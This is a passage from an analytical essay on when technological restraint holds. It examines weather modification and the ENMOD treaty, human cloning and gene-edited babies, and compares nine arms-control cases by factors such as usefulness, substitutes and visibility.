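It is hard to tell whether the seeding worked. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it raised rainfall by up to 30 percent in limited areas. In June 1971, analysts thought seeded rain had reached a road in 329 cases, and reconnaissance confirmed serious water damage in 46 of them, but typhoons also brought heavy rain that month. The officer who briefed the senators called the results "limited and unverifiable". Dennis Doolin, a Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, said he wouldn't have known the difference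 between 21 inches of rain and 23 if he had been standing under it. The CIA's *Weather Modification in Southeast Asia* describes a clearer success in the agency's own "mud-making" experiments, in which a road slid into a valley.

According to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*, the columnist Jack Anderson revealed in March 1971 that the Air Force had been making rain over the trail since 1967. Senator Claiborne Pell asked the Pentagon about it for three months, learned only that the answer was classified, and published the correspondence. In April 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators that the United States had never made rain over North Vietnam. He corrected himself in January 1974, explaining that he had just learned of flights there in 1967 and 1968. Doolin was not among the about 1,400 people who had known about the operation, and first heard of it because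 of Anderson's column.

American forces also sprayed herbicides such as Agent Orange over large areas of Vietnamese forest. The herbicides killed plants directly and did obvious, lasting damage, while cloud seeding, which people often conflate with the spraying, changed where and when some rain fell. Cloud seeding prompted American senators to ask for a treaty. Herbicides came into the negotiations later, when other governments asked what the treaty would cover.

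### A treaty with a threshold

Pell worried less about rainmaking than about the weapons that might follow it, such as steered hurricanes or artificial earthquakes. In July 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 for his resolution, which called for a treaty banning environmental weapons and any research on them.

The administration wanted something narrower. In August 1974 Michael Guhin set out the options for the National Security Council in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*. The State Department wanted to ban all environmental warfare, including rainmaking and fogmaking. The Pentagon wanted to ban only techniques with "long-lasting, widespread, or severe effects", so that it could still make rain or fog on a battlefield. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no treaty but thought the Pentagon's version would not seriously harm the country's military position.

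Kissinger recommended the Pentagon's version to President Ford as the starting point for talks with the Soviet Union, but warned in a memo that critics would accuse the United States of banning "everything except the things we know how to do and have done". Ford approved the Pentagon's version despite the warning.

The negotiators kept the threshold almost word for word. In December 1976 the UN General Assembly adopted the Environmental Modification Convention, known as ENMOD, by 96 votes to 8 with 30 abstentions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Environmental Modification Convention*. It opened for signature in May 1977 and came into force in October 1978. It has nearly 80 members, including the United States, Russia and China.

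Members may not make hostile use of environmental modification techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects and that damage or injure another member. The negotiators agreed on what the three words mean, as the ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a Red Cross factsheet, explains:

- *Widespread* means covering several hundred square kilometres.
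- *Long-lasting* means lasting for months, or about a season.
- *Severe* means seriously disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

One of the three is enough. The definitions are in a set of "Understandings" in the negotiating record, not in the treaty itself, according to the page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

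The treaty allows peaceful use, and members promise to share what they learn about it. Unlike Pell's draft, the treaty doesn't forbid military research. A member that suspects a violation can ask for a committee of experts to establish the facts, or complain to the UN Security Council, which can investigate. But the Council's five permanent members can veto any action against themselves. Members have met to review the treaty only twice, in 1984 and 1992. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third meeting, fewer than ten said yes.

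Under the treaty's threshold, an army may still cover an airfield in fog for a morning or muddy a few roads for a week, provided it does no serious harm. The treaty also doesn't prohibit an army from doing more serious harm to a country that hasn't joined it.

Kissinger thought the threshold would leave operations like Popeye lawful, but the definitions agreed two years later make that doubtful. The Pentagon's briefing officer said that continuous seeding under ideal conditions might affect an area 20 miles across, or about 800 square kilometres, and the operation aimed to keep roads muddy for a longer season. Under those definitions, such an operation could be both widespread and long-lasting, but a government accused of it could reply that nobody can distinguish the rain it caused from ordinary monsoon rain.

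### Burning oil and a broken dam

Two later acts of destruction were certainly big enough to pass the treaty's threshold. Whether the treaty covers them depends on who did them and on what counts as an environmental modification technique. The treaty defines such a technique as a way of changing the earth through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes".

Most legal scholars have read that narrowly, as covering only attacks in which a force of nature does the damage, such as an artificial tsunami. On a broader reading, it covers any deliberate attack on the environment, however crude the method. The 1992 review conference moved towards the broader reading when it agreed that hostile use of herbicides, which doesn't unleash any force of nature, is banned if the effects pass the threshold. But members did not agree on whether the same applies to other simple methods, such as fire.

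In 1991 Iraqi forces in Kuwait set fire to oil wells and polluted the Gulf with oil. This did not violate the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), because Iraq had never joined it. Argentina said in 1992 that it would otherwise have been a clear-cut violation. That is true only if the treaty is read broadly enough to cover damage from burning and spilling oil, since Iraq was not trying to change the weather.

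The Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine is a better candidate, because Russia and Ukraine both belong to the treaty. The dam, on the Dnieper River, burst on 6 June 2023 while Russian forces held it. Truth Hounds investigated the collapse and ruled out wear and tear and Ukrainian shelling. It cited seismic records of several explosions and satellite images that suggested a blast from inside. Pantazopoulos (2023), in *Reflections on the Destruction of the Nova Kakhovka Dam*, also thought the available evidence pointed to Russia.

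The damage easily meets the definitions. UN environmental experts found that some habitats will need 30 to 40 years to recover and that much of the harm is probably irreversible (Daily Maverick, 2025). *Is International Law Adequate?* (Cáceres Solari, 2025) describes a new ecosystem forming two years after the flood, but that doesn't affect the legal question, since a few months of damage would be enough.

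It is less clear whether blowing up a dam manipulates a natural process. Arguably it does, because the river did most of the damage, not the explosive. South Korea declared when it joined ENMOD that deliberately changing the natural state of rivers counts. On the other hand, a Soviet draft of 1974 expressly mentioned flooding and the destruction of waterworks, and the later text left them out. The answer also depends on intention. If Russia wanted to flood the valley, it used the river as a weapon. If it only wanted to destroy the dam as a crossing, the flood was a side effect, which the treaty doesn't cover.

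If Russia meant to cause the flood, this was probably a violation. Ukraine could take the case to the Security Council, but Russia has a veto there.

### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

No state is known to have used the weather as a weapon since 1972. The treaty could explain this, or the weather could be a poor weapon.

The timing makes it hard to credit the treaty with ending the rainmaking flights. The last one took place in July 1972, more than four years before the General Assembly adopted ENMOD. Also in July 1972, the United States renounced hostile climate modification, which it had no means of carrying out.

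American officials also had a low opinion of these weapons before there was any treaty to justify. In *Fulbright Letter—Pell Resolution*, Pollack told Kissinger in 1973 that the State Department had concluded that basic physical constraints severely limited their military value. The Department of Defense's *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity*, from 1974, called the state of the art "minimal" even for fog and rain, the most advanced areas. Guhin explained that to use rain, an army needs an opportunity that rain would help it exploit, suitable clouds in the same place at the same time, and aircraft ready to seed them. He called weather modification a "weapon of opportunity", which an army can't plan a campaign around. Larger effects would be hard to control, and an attacker that changed the climate might ruin its own harvests.

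More than a hundred countries have never joined ENMOD, and none of them is known to have used the weather as a weapon either. If the treaty were the main thing holding states back, some of these countries would probably have tried. Many lack the means, but cloud seeding needs little more than aircraft and silver iodide.

The record of non-use is uncertain because small operations could have gone unnoticed since then. Guhin thought the chance of detecting scattered seeding flights was low, and the public learned of Popeye from a newspaper column, not from anyone noticing the extra rain. A programme with large effects would be much harder to hide.

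The treaty may still have had some influence. The Pentagon's secrecy about Popeye suggests that officials expected embarrassment, which a ban makes worse. A ban also gives opponents of a new programme an argument before anybody has spent money on it. But the lack of a weapon worth having had a much larger effect.

Better technology could change that, but it doesn't seem to have done so yet. Sandberg, writing half a century after Popeye, found that militarily useful weather modification was still unrealised. Cloud seeding still depends on finding suitable clouds. When Delhi tried it in October 2025 to clear smog, hardly any rain fell because the clouds held too little moisture. A method this unreliable is not going to stop an army. ENMOD would face its first serious test if somebody learned to steer hurricanes.

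Scharre and Lamberth list environmental modification among the successes of arms control, but it is hard to find anything that ENMOD has stopped. Dropping it from the updated count would lower the middle success rate only from 51 to 50 percent.

### What this does to the inductive claim

Whether the weak version, that every powerful technology is abused at least once, holds here depends on what counts as one technology. If rainmaking counts on its own, the answer is unclear. Popeye was a hostile use of it, but abuse requires serious harm, and nobody has shown that the extra rain killed anyone. The Pentagon, assessing its own operation, expected no significant danger to people in the area, who lived in houses on stilts and mostly owned boats. If all environmental modification, including herbicides, counts as one technology, the weak version holds because of Agent Orange.

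The strong version of the claim, which requires heavy and repeated abuse, fails for weather modification. The United States used it repeatedly, but 2,602 flights seem to have done little more than lengthen a muddy season. However, rainmaking, like the blinding laser, is hardly a powerful technology, so this is weak evidence against the claim. The climate control that von Neumann forecast would be a better test, but nobody has it yet.

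ENMOD has been in force for 48 years, but it is poor evidence that some restrictions on useful technologies last, since American officials agreed to it largely because they expected to lose little. The ban on blinding lasers is better evidence, because the US Army had at least ordered some.

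## Human reproductive cloning and the contrast with gene-edited babies

Human reproductive cloning, which means making a child with the same genes as another person, is a better test of restraint than climate control, because scientists could probably do it. They have been able to grow cloned human embryos in the laboratory since 2013 and reported the first cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child. Most scientists also thought it wrong to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, but one researcher did it anyway, and three children were born.

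### How cloning works

Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Scientists in Scotland took cells from a ewe's udder and made them almost dormant. They removed the nucleus, which holds the genes, from another sheep's unfertilised egg and used an electric current to fuse the egg with an udder cell. The egg then developed as if a sperm had fertilised it, and they put the embryo into a third sheep. They fused 277 eggs and got one lamb, according to Minnesota Daily's *Scientists clone adult mammal for first time*.

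Researchers who clone human embryos start the same way but stop after five or six days. Instead of putting the embryo in a womb, they take cells from it to grow embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any kind of tissue. If the genes came from a patient, the patient's immune system should accept that tissue. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk claimed to have done this in 2004, but the work was fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its cloning research before it made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, partly by adding caffeine to the culture. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely points out in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that the team never tried to start a pregnancy. By 2013 there was less need for cloned embryos, because researchers had learned in 2007 to make very similar cells directly from human skin.

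Monkeys are the best guide to how human cloning might go. In 2018, a Shanghai team reported two live births from about 80 cloned embryos. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reported five live births from 325 embryos. Rhesus monkeys were harder to clone. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that most of the cloned fetuses died early in pregnancy and that the placentas were abnormal. The researchers then moved the inner part of a cloned embryo, which becomes the animal, into the outer shell of an ordinary embryo, which becomes the placenta. This produced one healthy male, who was still alive two years later.

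| Animal | Cloned embryos | Live births | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep (Dolly) | 277 fused eggs | 1 | 0.4% |
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018 | About 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Long-tailed macaques, 2019 | 325 | 5 | 1.5% |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method | 484 | 1, which died within a day | 0.2% |
| Rhesus monkeys, with an ordinary embryo's outer shell | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |

For each live birth, the 2019 experiment used 65 embryos and 13 surrogate mothers (65 surrogates in total). A woman having fertility treatment typically provides 10 to 20 eggs per round of collection. At the same success rate, one cloned baby would therefore take four to seven rounds even if every egg produced a usable embryo. It would also take about 13 women willing to become pregnant, most of whom would miscarry or never become pregnant.

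### Bans, a divided vote and false claims

After Dolly, governments rushed to ban human cloning or to announce that they had already banned it. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It binds only the states that ratify it.

Nearly all countries at the United Nations opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Some wanted a treaty against both, but the attempt to write one failed. In February 2005 the General Assembly's legal committee narrowly approved a non-binding declaration instead. It asks states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The text doesn't define when life begins, and McCook reports in *UN bans reproductive cloning* that one diplomat called it intentionally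 ambiguous. The full Assembly adopted the declaration in March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

Many countries have never banned reproductive cloning, according to Greely. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still claimed authority over human cloning and used it against one of the would-be cloners.

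The Raëlians, a religious movement, believed that aliens had told them to clone people. Soon after Dolly's birth became public, they founded a company called Clonaid, which ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the FDA stopped it. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas and announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl named Eve had been born. By 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. Comparing a child's DNA with the supposed original's would have settled the matter, but Clonaid refused independent tests, citing the families' privacy. Hardly anyone believes the claims, since even the best-equipped laboratories at the time couldn't grow a cloned human embryo for a week.

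Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, also said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. The physicist Richard Seed got a lot of press for his cloning plans but seems not to have acted on them.

### Why there is no cloned child

In February 2026, *Почему ученые до сих пор не клонировали человека*, an article on the Russian popular-science site Hi-News.ru, reported that there was still no officially recognised human clone. Research on animal cloning continues. In *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts*, a Japanese team cloned embryos of the marmoset, a small monkey, but it too was seeking stem cells.

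A secret human clone is possible, because a healthy one would look like any other child, or like a much younger twin of the person cloned. But at the success rates seen in monkeys, each birth would also involve about a dozen women with failed pregnancies, and it would be hard to keep them all quiet.

Law can't be the main reason for the absence of cloned babies. It closed a laboratory in West Virginia, but Clonaid's move to the Bahamas shows how easily a determined group could get around it.

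Danger is a stronger explanation. *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning*, a 2002 report from the US National Academies, concluded from the animal evidence that cloning a person would be dangerous for the woman, the fetus and the newborn, and would probably fail. Robert Lanza, who has cloned human embryos for research, told Scientific American that about 25 percent of cloned animals have obvious problems. He compared human cloning to launching a baby in a rocket with an even chance of exploding.

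Professional norms, like the danger, discourage human reproductive cloning. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called it unethical and warned scientists not to ignore public opposition, according to The Scientist's *Royal Society calls for moratorium on human reproductive cloning*. Although such norms didn't restrain the Raëlians, they did restrain the few people with the skill to clone a primate, who work in laboratories that depend on grants and a good reputation.

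Sandberg offers a simpler explanation, that the restriction on cloning seems to have succeeded "simply because the demand for the technology is very low". The timing of the announcements gives him some support. Between 1997 and 2004 several people announced that they would clone a human, though nobody could. Darnovsky (2018), in *First monkeys, and then us?*, thought the controversy had faded partly because scientists couldn't clone other primates, and expected the birth of cloned monkeys to revive the arguments in favour of human cloning. Two years later Greely could find nobody who had even announced a plan. He called this a real mystery, because there were still grieving parents, ambitious young scientists and self-absorbed billionaires.

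Low demand is probably the best single explanation for the absence of human clones, but demand also depends on how dangerous the procedure is. People pay companies to clone their dogs, and two decades after Dolly, Vice reported that one firm had cloned about 800. Some of the wish to replace a lost companion presumably applies to children too, but dog cloners can discard dozens of failures without risking prison. If human cloning were as safe as ordinary fertility treatment, some people would surely ask for it, though nobody knows how many. The absence of clones since 2018 shows that few people want a cloned child badly enough to accept the present risks.

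For most of the period since Dolly, people tried or wanted to clone humans and failed, rather than holding back.

### The gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the change can pass to later generations. Doctors already edit other cells in patients, such as liver cells, but those changes normally end with the patient. The usual tool is CRISPR, which researchers began using to edit DNA in 2012. It cuts DNA at a chosen point, and the cell repairs the cut, sometimes in the way the researcher wanted.

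In 2015 a UNESCO bioethics panel called for a moratorium on heritable editing. It wanted to allow changes to human genes only for medical purposes and only if descendants didn't inherit them, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). The Oviedo Convention, the European treaty to which the cloning protocol belongs, went further by legally binding its members. Twenty-nine states have ratified it, according to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. China isn't one of them, and its guidelines against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos carried no criminal penalty.

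In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. A Chinese court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical approval, which helped him get past the rules. It convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

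The medical case for the experiment was poor. The fathers had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent them from passing it on by washing their sperm. The more likely motive was to be first. Greely groups He Jiankui with the young scientists who expect the world to hail them as Galileos, even if it rejects them at first.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists asked governments to declare that they would allow no heritable editing for about five years (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*). In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations asked for ten years. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also proposes denying funding, academic credit and equipment to anyone who edits embryos for pregnancies without permission. These groups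 represent companies and researchers who edit patients' non-reproductive cells, and they say a scandal over babies could damage their field. They therefore have an interest in the ban, but their safety concerns may still be valid.

The organisations repeated their call in November 2025, after news reports about companies that wanted to edit embryos (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the same case in August 2026.

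### Companies and investors

Two of those companies, the American start-ups Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have closed, the first because it ran out of money and the second because its founders fell out. But another, Preventive, in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. These details come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Cathy Tie, one of Manhattan's founders, has since started Origin Genomics, which aims to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

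American law blocks these companies for now. For about ten years, Congress has used a rider on its annual spending bills to stop the FDA from considering any trial with edited embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics wanted the rider revised and that Preventive was considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. Origin says it will work only in the United States.

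University scientists are also testing the informal limits. In 2026 a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported changing human embryos with base editing, a more precise method that avoids cutting both strands of DNA. The team started no pregnancies. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, says the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American laboratories. Egli says medical use would be premature.

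His results support that. Most of the embryos were *mosaics*, in which some cells carried different edits from others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, so they could find the right edit in those cells and miss a harmful one elsewhere.

### Why editing happened and cloning didn't

The medical need for heritable editing is small. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing helps only when every embryo would inherit the disease, which a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated would affect fewer than a dozen American births a year. The number is larger elsewhere. Perhaps 200 couples in India face this problem with one blood disorder, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa face it with sickle cell disease.

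So investors can hardly be counting on American patients who have no other option. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, showed a slide headed "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He said that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing can deliver them, because intelligence depends on many genes as well as on upbringing, but the promise can attract money before anyone has fulfilled it. Greely suspects that editing drew attention away from cloning by offering an improved child rather than one much like somebody who already exists.

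Editing is also far easier to attempt than cloning. In principle, a clinic could inject CRISPR into the egg along with the sperm and then continue with ordinary fertility treatment. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated that this might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Because the embryo comes from normal fertilisation, it doesn't have to reset an adult cell's DNA. Editing safely is harder, but someone who only wants to be first can ignore safety. He Jiankui's small project produced three live births, while someone cloning a human could expect about as many failures as the monkey researchers had.

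Since editing is easier and more attractive than cloning, we can't tell from two cases which difference mattered more. He Jiankui's experiment suggests that a technology can be abused without strong public demand. Couples weren't campaigning for edited babies in 2018, but one skilled and ambitious man was enough to produce them, and many more people can edit an embryo than can clone a monkey.

### Whether cloning would be abuse

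A person who cloned a child would probably want the child to be healthy, so cloning isn't obviously a deliberate use of technology to do serious harm. In *On Cloning* (2004), the British philosopher John Harris argued that most objections to cloning fail once safety is set aside. Identical twins also share their genes, and nobody thinks this wrongs them. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, warned about cloning in 1971 but later promoted it, according to Darnovsky.

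Opponents reply that twins grow up together, whereas a clone would follow someone whose life people had already seen. Parents who had cloned a dead child or a famous pianist might find it hard to let the clone become anyone else. That is a reasonable worry, but other parents also burden their children with expectations, and we don't normally call that abuse.

Safety is the stronger objection, at least today. Anyone who tried to clone a person now would know that most of the pregnancies would fail and that a baby might be born sick or die within days. That would be reckless, but whether recklessness is abuse depends on how strictly one reads "deliberate". The same doubt applies to He Jiankui, who deceived the authorities and took a serious risk with other people's children, though nobody has reported health problems in the twins.

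He's experiment supports the weak version of the inductive claim less than it might seem to, because breaking a restriction isn't in itself abuse. Nobody has confirmed a single use of cloning to make a child, but this is poor evidence against either the weak or the strong version, because a method that would at best produce one more baby, with familiar genes, is hardly a powerful technology.

Human cloning is weaker evidence against the no-restraint version of the claim than it appears. Dolly was announced 29 years ago, but restraint counts only from the time when somebody could have cloned a person. That was 2013 at the earliest, or 2018 if we require evidence that cloned primates can survive. Durable restraint takes decades, and this has lasted only eight to thirteen years, during which few people wanted the technology.

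The restriction on heritable editing was broken within three years of UNESCO's call, but it did not collapse as the rules on submarines did. The Chinese authorities punished He Jiankui, other scientists condemned him, and nobody has announced another edited baby in the eight years since. That is some evidence that a restriction can survive a violation when the violator gains little by it, though the companies now raising money hope to gain much more.

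## What separated restraint from abuse

Cloning is unattractive, dangerous and difficult, so the absence of cloned children can't show which of these matters most. Other cases of restraint have the same problem. Comparing them with cases where restraint collapsed, and looking for features that only one group has, helps.

The table scores nine cases on eight factors. Each row covers the use of a technology to do harm or, for cloning, to make a child. "Usefulness" means what people expected from the technology when they had to decide, not how well it later worked.

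| Case | Usefulness | Substitute | Capable actors | Violation visible | Rule clear | Fear of reply in kind | Revulsion | Timing of ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Medium | Yes | Many | Rarely | Yes | Some | High | Before wide use | Rare use since 1945 |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes | Some | Partly | Yes | Some | High | Before use | Held |
| Environmental modification | Low | Yes | Few | Rarely | No | Little | Some | After light use | Held |
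| Reproductive cloning | Low | Yes | Few | Rarely | Mostly | None | High | Before use | No confirmed birth |
| Chemical weapons, since 1925 | Medium | Yes | Many | Usually | Yes | High between equals | High | After heavy use | Mostly held |
| Nuclear weapons, since 1945 | High | No | Nine | Yes | Yes | High | High | No ban that owners accept | No use |
| Bombing of cities, to 1945 | High | No | Some | Yes, but not the intent | No | High | High | Before wide use | Collapsed |
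| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High | No | Some | Usually | Partly | Little | Some | After heavy use | Collapsed |
| Land mines, since 1997 | Low to high | Partly | Many | Partly | Mostly | Little | High | After heavy use | Mixed |

### Doubtful scores

Usefulness is the hardest column to fill in. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares several kinds of arms control, describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable, hard to control and of limited strategic value. That would justify a rating of "low" for both, but "medium" takes into account the 60,000 people in the Soviet germ programme and Britain's plan to gas captured ports.

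Bombing gets "high" because air forces believed it was effective. Hugh Trenchard, who headed Britain's Royal Air Force, argued that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to property, apparently without evidence. But Scharre and Lamberth find no sign that political leaders in Britain or Germany expected bombing to bring a quick surrender, so "medium" is also defensible. The "no" for substitutes refers to Britain after the fall of France, when it had almost no other way to attack German industry.

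The score for land mines depends on which country assigns it. The five countries that left the treaty all cited the change in their security since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to UN News (2025). A country with friendly neighbours would score mines much lower.

Visibility also has several meanings. A gas attack is obvious, but investigators can take years to establish who carried it out. An eye doctor can recognise a laser burn without knowing whether anyone designed the laser to blind. Germ weapons are even harder to spot before an attack because the equipment used to make them has many peaceful uses.

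### Sandberg's conditions

Sandberg looked at civilian bans as well as military ones and found three conditions under which a ban can work:

- The equipment is large, expensive and visible, or its use is obvious.
- Few people want the technology.
- One authority makes and enforces the decision.

Online gambling in the United States came close to meeting the last condition. A 2006 law left gambling sites legal but stopped banks and card companies from paying them, and a market aimed at Americans never grew. Bans tend to fail under the opposite conditions, when people can develop the technology cheaply and secretly, when they have strong reasons to want it, or when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. Recreational drugs remain widespread after decades of policing because so many people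 want them.

Sandberg doesn't say whether a ban needs all three conditions or only one. If one is enough, visibility should have protected cities and merchant ships from attack, because bombers and submarines are big, expensive machines and a burning city is impossible to overlook. If a ban needs all three, hardly any case in the table qualifies, because no single authority decides for every government, and the bans on gas and blinding lasers should have failed.

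Demand alone fits the cases better. Restraint held for blinding lasers, weather weapons and cloned children, which few people wanted, but collapsed for submarines and bombers, which navies and air forces badly wanted. Nuclear weapons are the clear exception, since nine governments want them enough to own them but none has used them in war for 81 years. Gas is a partial exception, because the great powers of the Second World War wanted it enough to store thousands of tons but did not use it in battle.

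Sandberg's conditions apply better to the spread of a technology than to its use. He explains that governments could not keep nuclear secrets but could restrict the materials and key components. His condition about a single authority is also more useful when applied inside each government, though this stretches his meaning. Leaders could keep gas locked in central depots, while bomber crews and submarine captains made their decisions far from the capital.

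In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas gives a partly overlapping list of conditions under which countries or companies hold back on their own that includes strong ownership by a single institution, public aversion, and a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable along the way. Blinding lasers don't fit the part about profit, since laser rangefinders were useful to armies long before anyone built a weapon to blind people.

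### Which factors match the results

Revulsion is high in seven of the nine rows, including the bombing of cities, so it can't explain why restraint held in some cases and collapsed in others. It may still help countries negotiate a ban. Timing doesn't explain it either. Governments restricted both blinding lasers and city bombing before either was in wide use, and only the laser ban lasted. Nor was restraint stronger where fewer countries had the capability. It held better for gas and germs, which many countries could make, than for bombing cities to ruins, which only a few could do.

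Fear of retaliation in kind was high for gas, nuclear weapons and city bombing. Countries bombed cities anyway, so this fear alone is not enough to ensure restraint.

How useful a technology was and whether it had a substitute match the results best. Restraint held, at least mostly, in all five cases where the technology had low or medium usefulness and a substitute existed. In the three cases with high usefulness and no substitute, restraint collapsed in all but nuclear weapons. But the two factors vary together, so the table can't show which of them matters. Comparing pairs of similar cases helps a little.

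### Pairs that differ in few respects

Armies had good substitutes for blinding lasers, while submarine crews had no other safe way to stop a merchant ship. This suggests that having substitutes matters, but submarines could also severely damage an enemy's economy, and no one expected rifle-mounted lasers to do that.

Britain and Germany make a closer pair, because both had submarines and were subject to the same rule on their use in both world wars. Only Britain could also stop enemy trade with surface ships, and Germany broke the rule first in both wars. But having an alternative to submarines didn't always make Britain cooperative. In 1915 Germany agreed to a United States proposal that neither side use submarines against merchant ships except to stop and search them, but Britain refused it.

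Italy gassed Ethiopians from 1935 but did not gas British troops a few years later, although the Geneva Protocol was in force throughout. The main difference was that Britain, unlike Ethiopia, could retaliate in kind. The Ethiopians' lack of masks can't fully explain Italy's choice, because Europe had poorly protected people too. Scharre and Lamberth note that civilians in cities would have been highly vulnerable, and that the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet had recommended dropping gas on them along with explosives. British and German bombers were already attacking those cities without using gas, and fear of retaliation explains this better than masks do.

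Fear of retaliation did not protect the same cities from explosives as it had from gas. The difference was that "no gas" was a clear line and "no bombs on civilians" was not. This is the best evidence in the table that clarity matters, because the governments, the war and the victims were the same in both cases. Reciprocity seems to work only when each side can tell what the other has decided.

Human cloning and gene editing faced similar laws, professional norms and public disgust, yet only gene editing has produced children. Public demand can't explain the difference, because there was none when He Jiankui edited embryos. When one person can act alone, average demand matters less than how much the most eager person wants the technology.

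The best comparison for visibility is between US-Soviet missile talks in 1964 and in the early 1970s. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes how the two countries tried to freeze their numbers of ballistic missiles in 1964. At the time, missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites had also improved and the arsenals had become more equal, but in a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts attributed the new ease of telling the rockets apart to the rockets themselves.

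### Development, possession and use

So far, "restraint" has mostly meant not using a technology. People can also refrain from developing it or from owning it, and few of the nine cases involved all three.

| Case | Development | Possession | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The US stopped in 1969; the Soviet Union carried on | The US destroyed its stocks; Soviet stocks are disputed | Rare since 1945 |
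| Blinding lasers | Legal, but the US cancelled its main programme | Legal, with no known stockpile | No confirmed case |
| Environmental modification | Legal | Legal | No known case since 1972 |
| Reproductive cloning | Work on cloned embryos continues | Not applicable | No confirmed birth |
| Chemical weapons | Banned in 1993, with breaches | 99 percent of declared stocks gone by 2022 | Much rarer, with repeated breaches |
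| Nuclear weapons | Most states that considered it stopped | Nine states | None since 1945 |
| Bombing of cities | No limit | No limit | Restraint collapsed |
| Submarines | No ban | No lasting limit | Restraint collapsed |
| Land mines | Members stopped; three that left plan to resume | Members destroyed more than 55 million | Fewer users, but Ukraine broke the ban |

Nuclear weapons since 1945, and gas between 1939 and 1945, show that governments can refrain from using a weapon they own. This restraint depends partly on ownership, because a country needs the weapon to threaten retaliation in kind. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that removing the weapon in peacetime would be safer, since a desperate army can't use what it doesn't have. They are right if every country complies, but if one cheats, the others can't retaliate in kind, which is the reward for cheating that von Neumann described.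 The Soviet Union had that advantage with germ weapons after 1969 and apparently never used them, but the United States could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

The 41 attempts at arms control counted earlier give a rough idea of which kinds of limits last. This table sorts them by what they restricted, mostly using Scharre and Lamberth's labels, and counts successes by the updated middle rule.

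| What the rule restricted | Attempts | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a weapon, often in a particular place | 6 | 6 |
| Developing, making or owning a weapon | 8 | 5 |
| All use of a weapon | 12 | 7 |
| Spread to other countries | 4 | 2 |
| Some uses of a weapon but not others | 4 | 0 |
| How many weapons a country may have | 4 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 1 |

The rules that allowed some uses covered city bombing, submarines, land mines before 1997 and incendiary weapons, and none fully succeeded. The environmental treaty could be counted with them because it allows small effects, which would make the record one success in five. Four of the six bans on deployment concern places where hardly anyone wanted weapons, so their record is less impressive than it looks.

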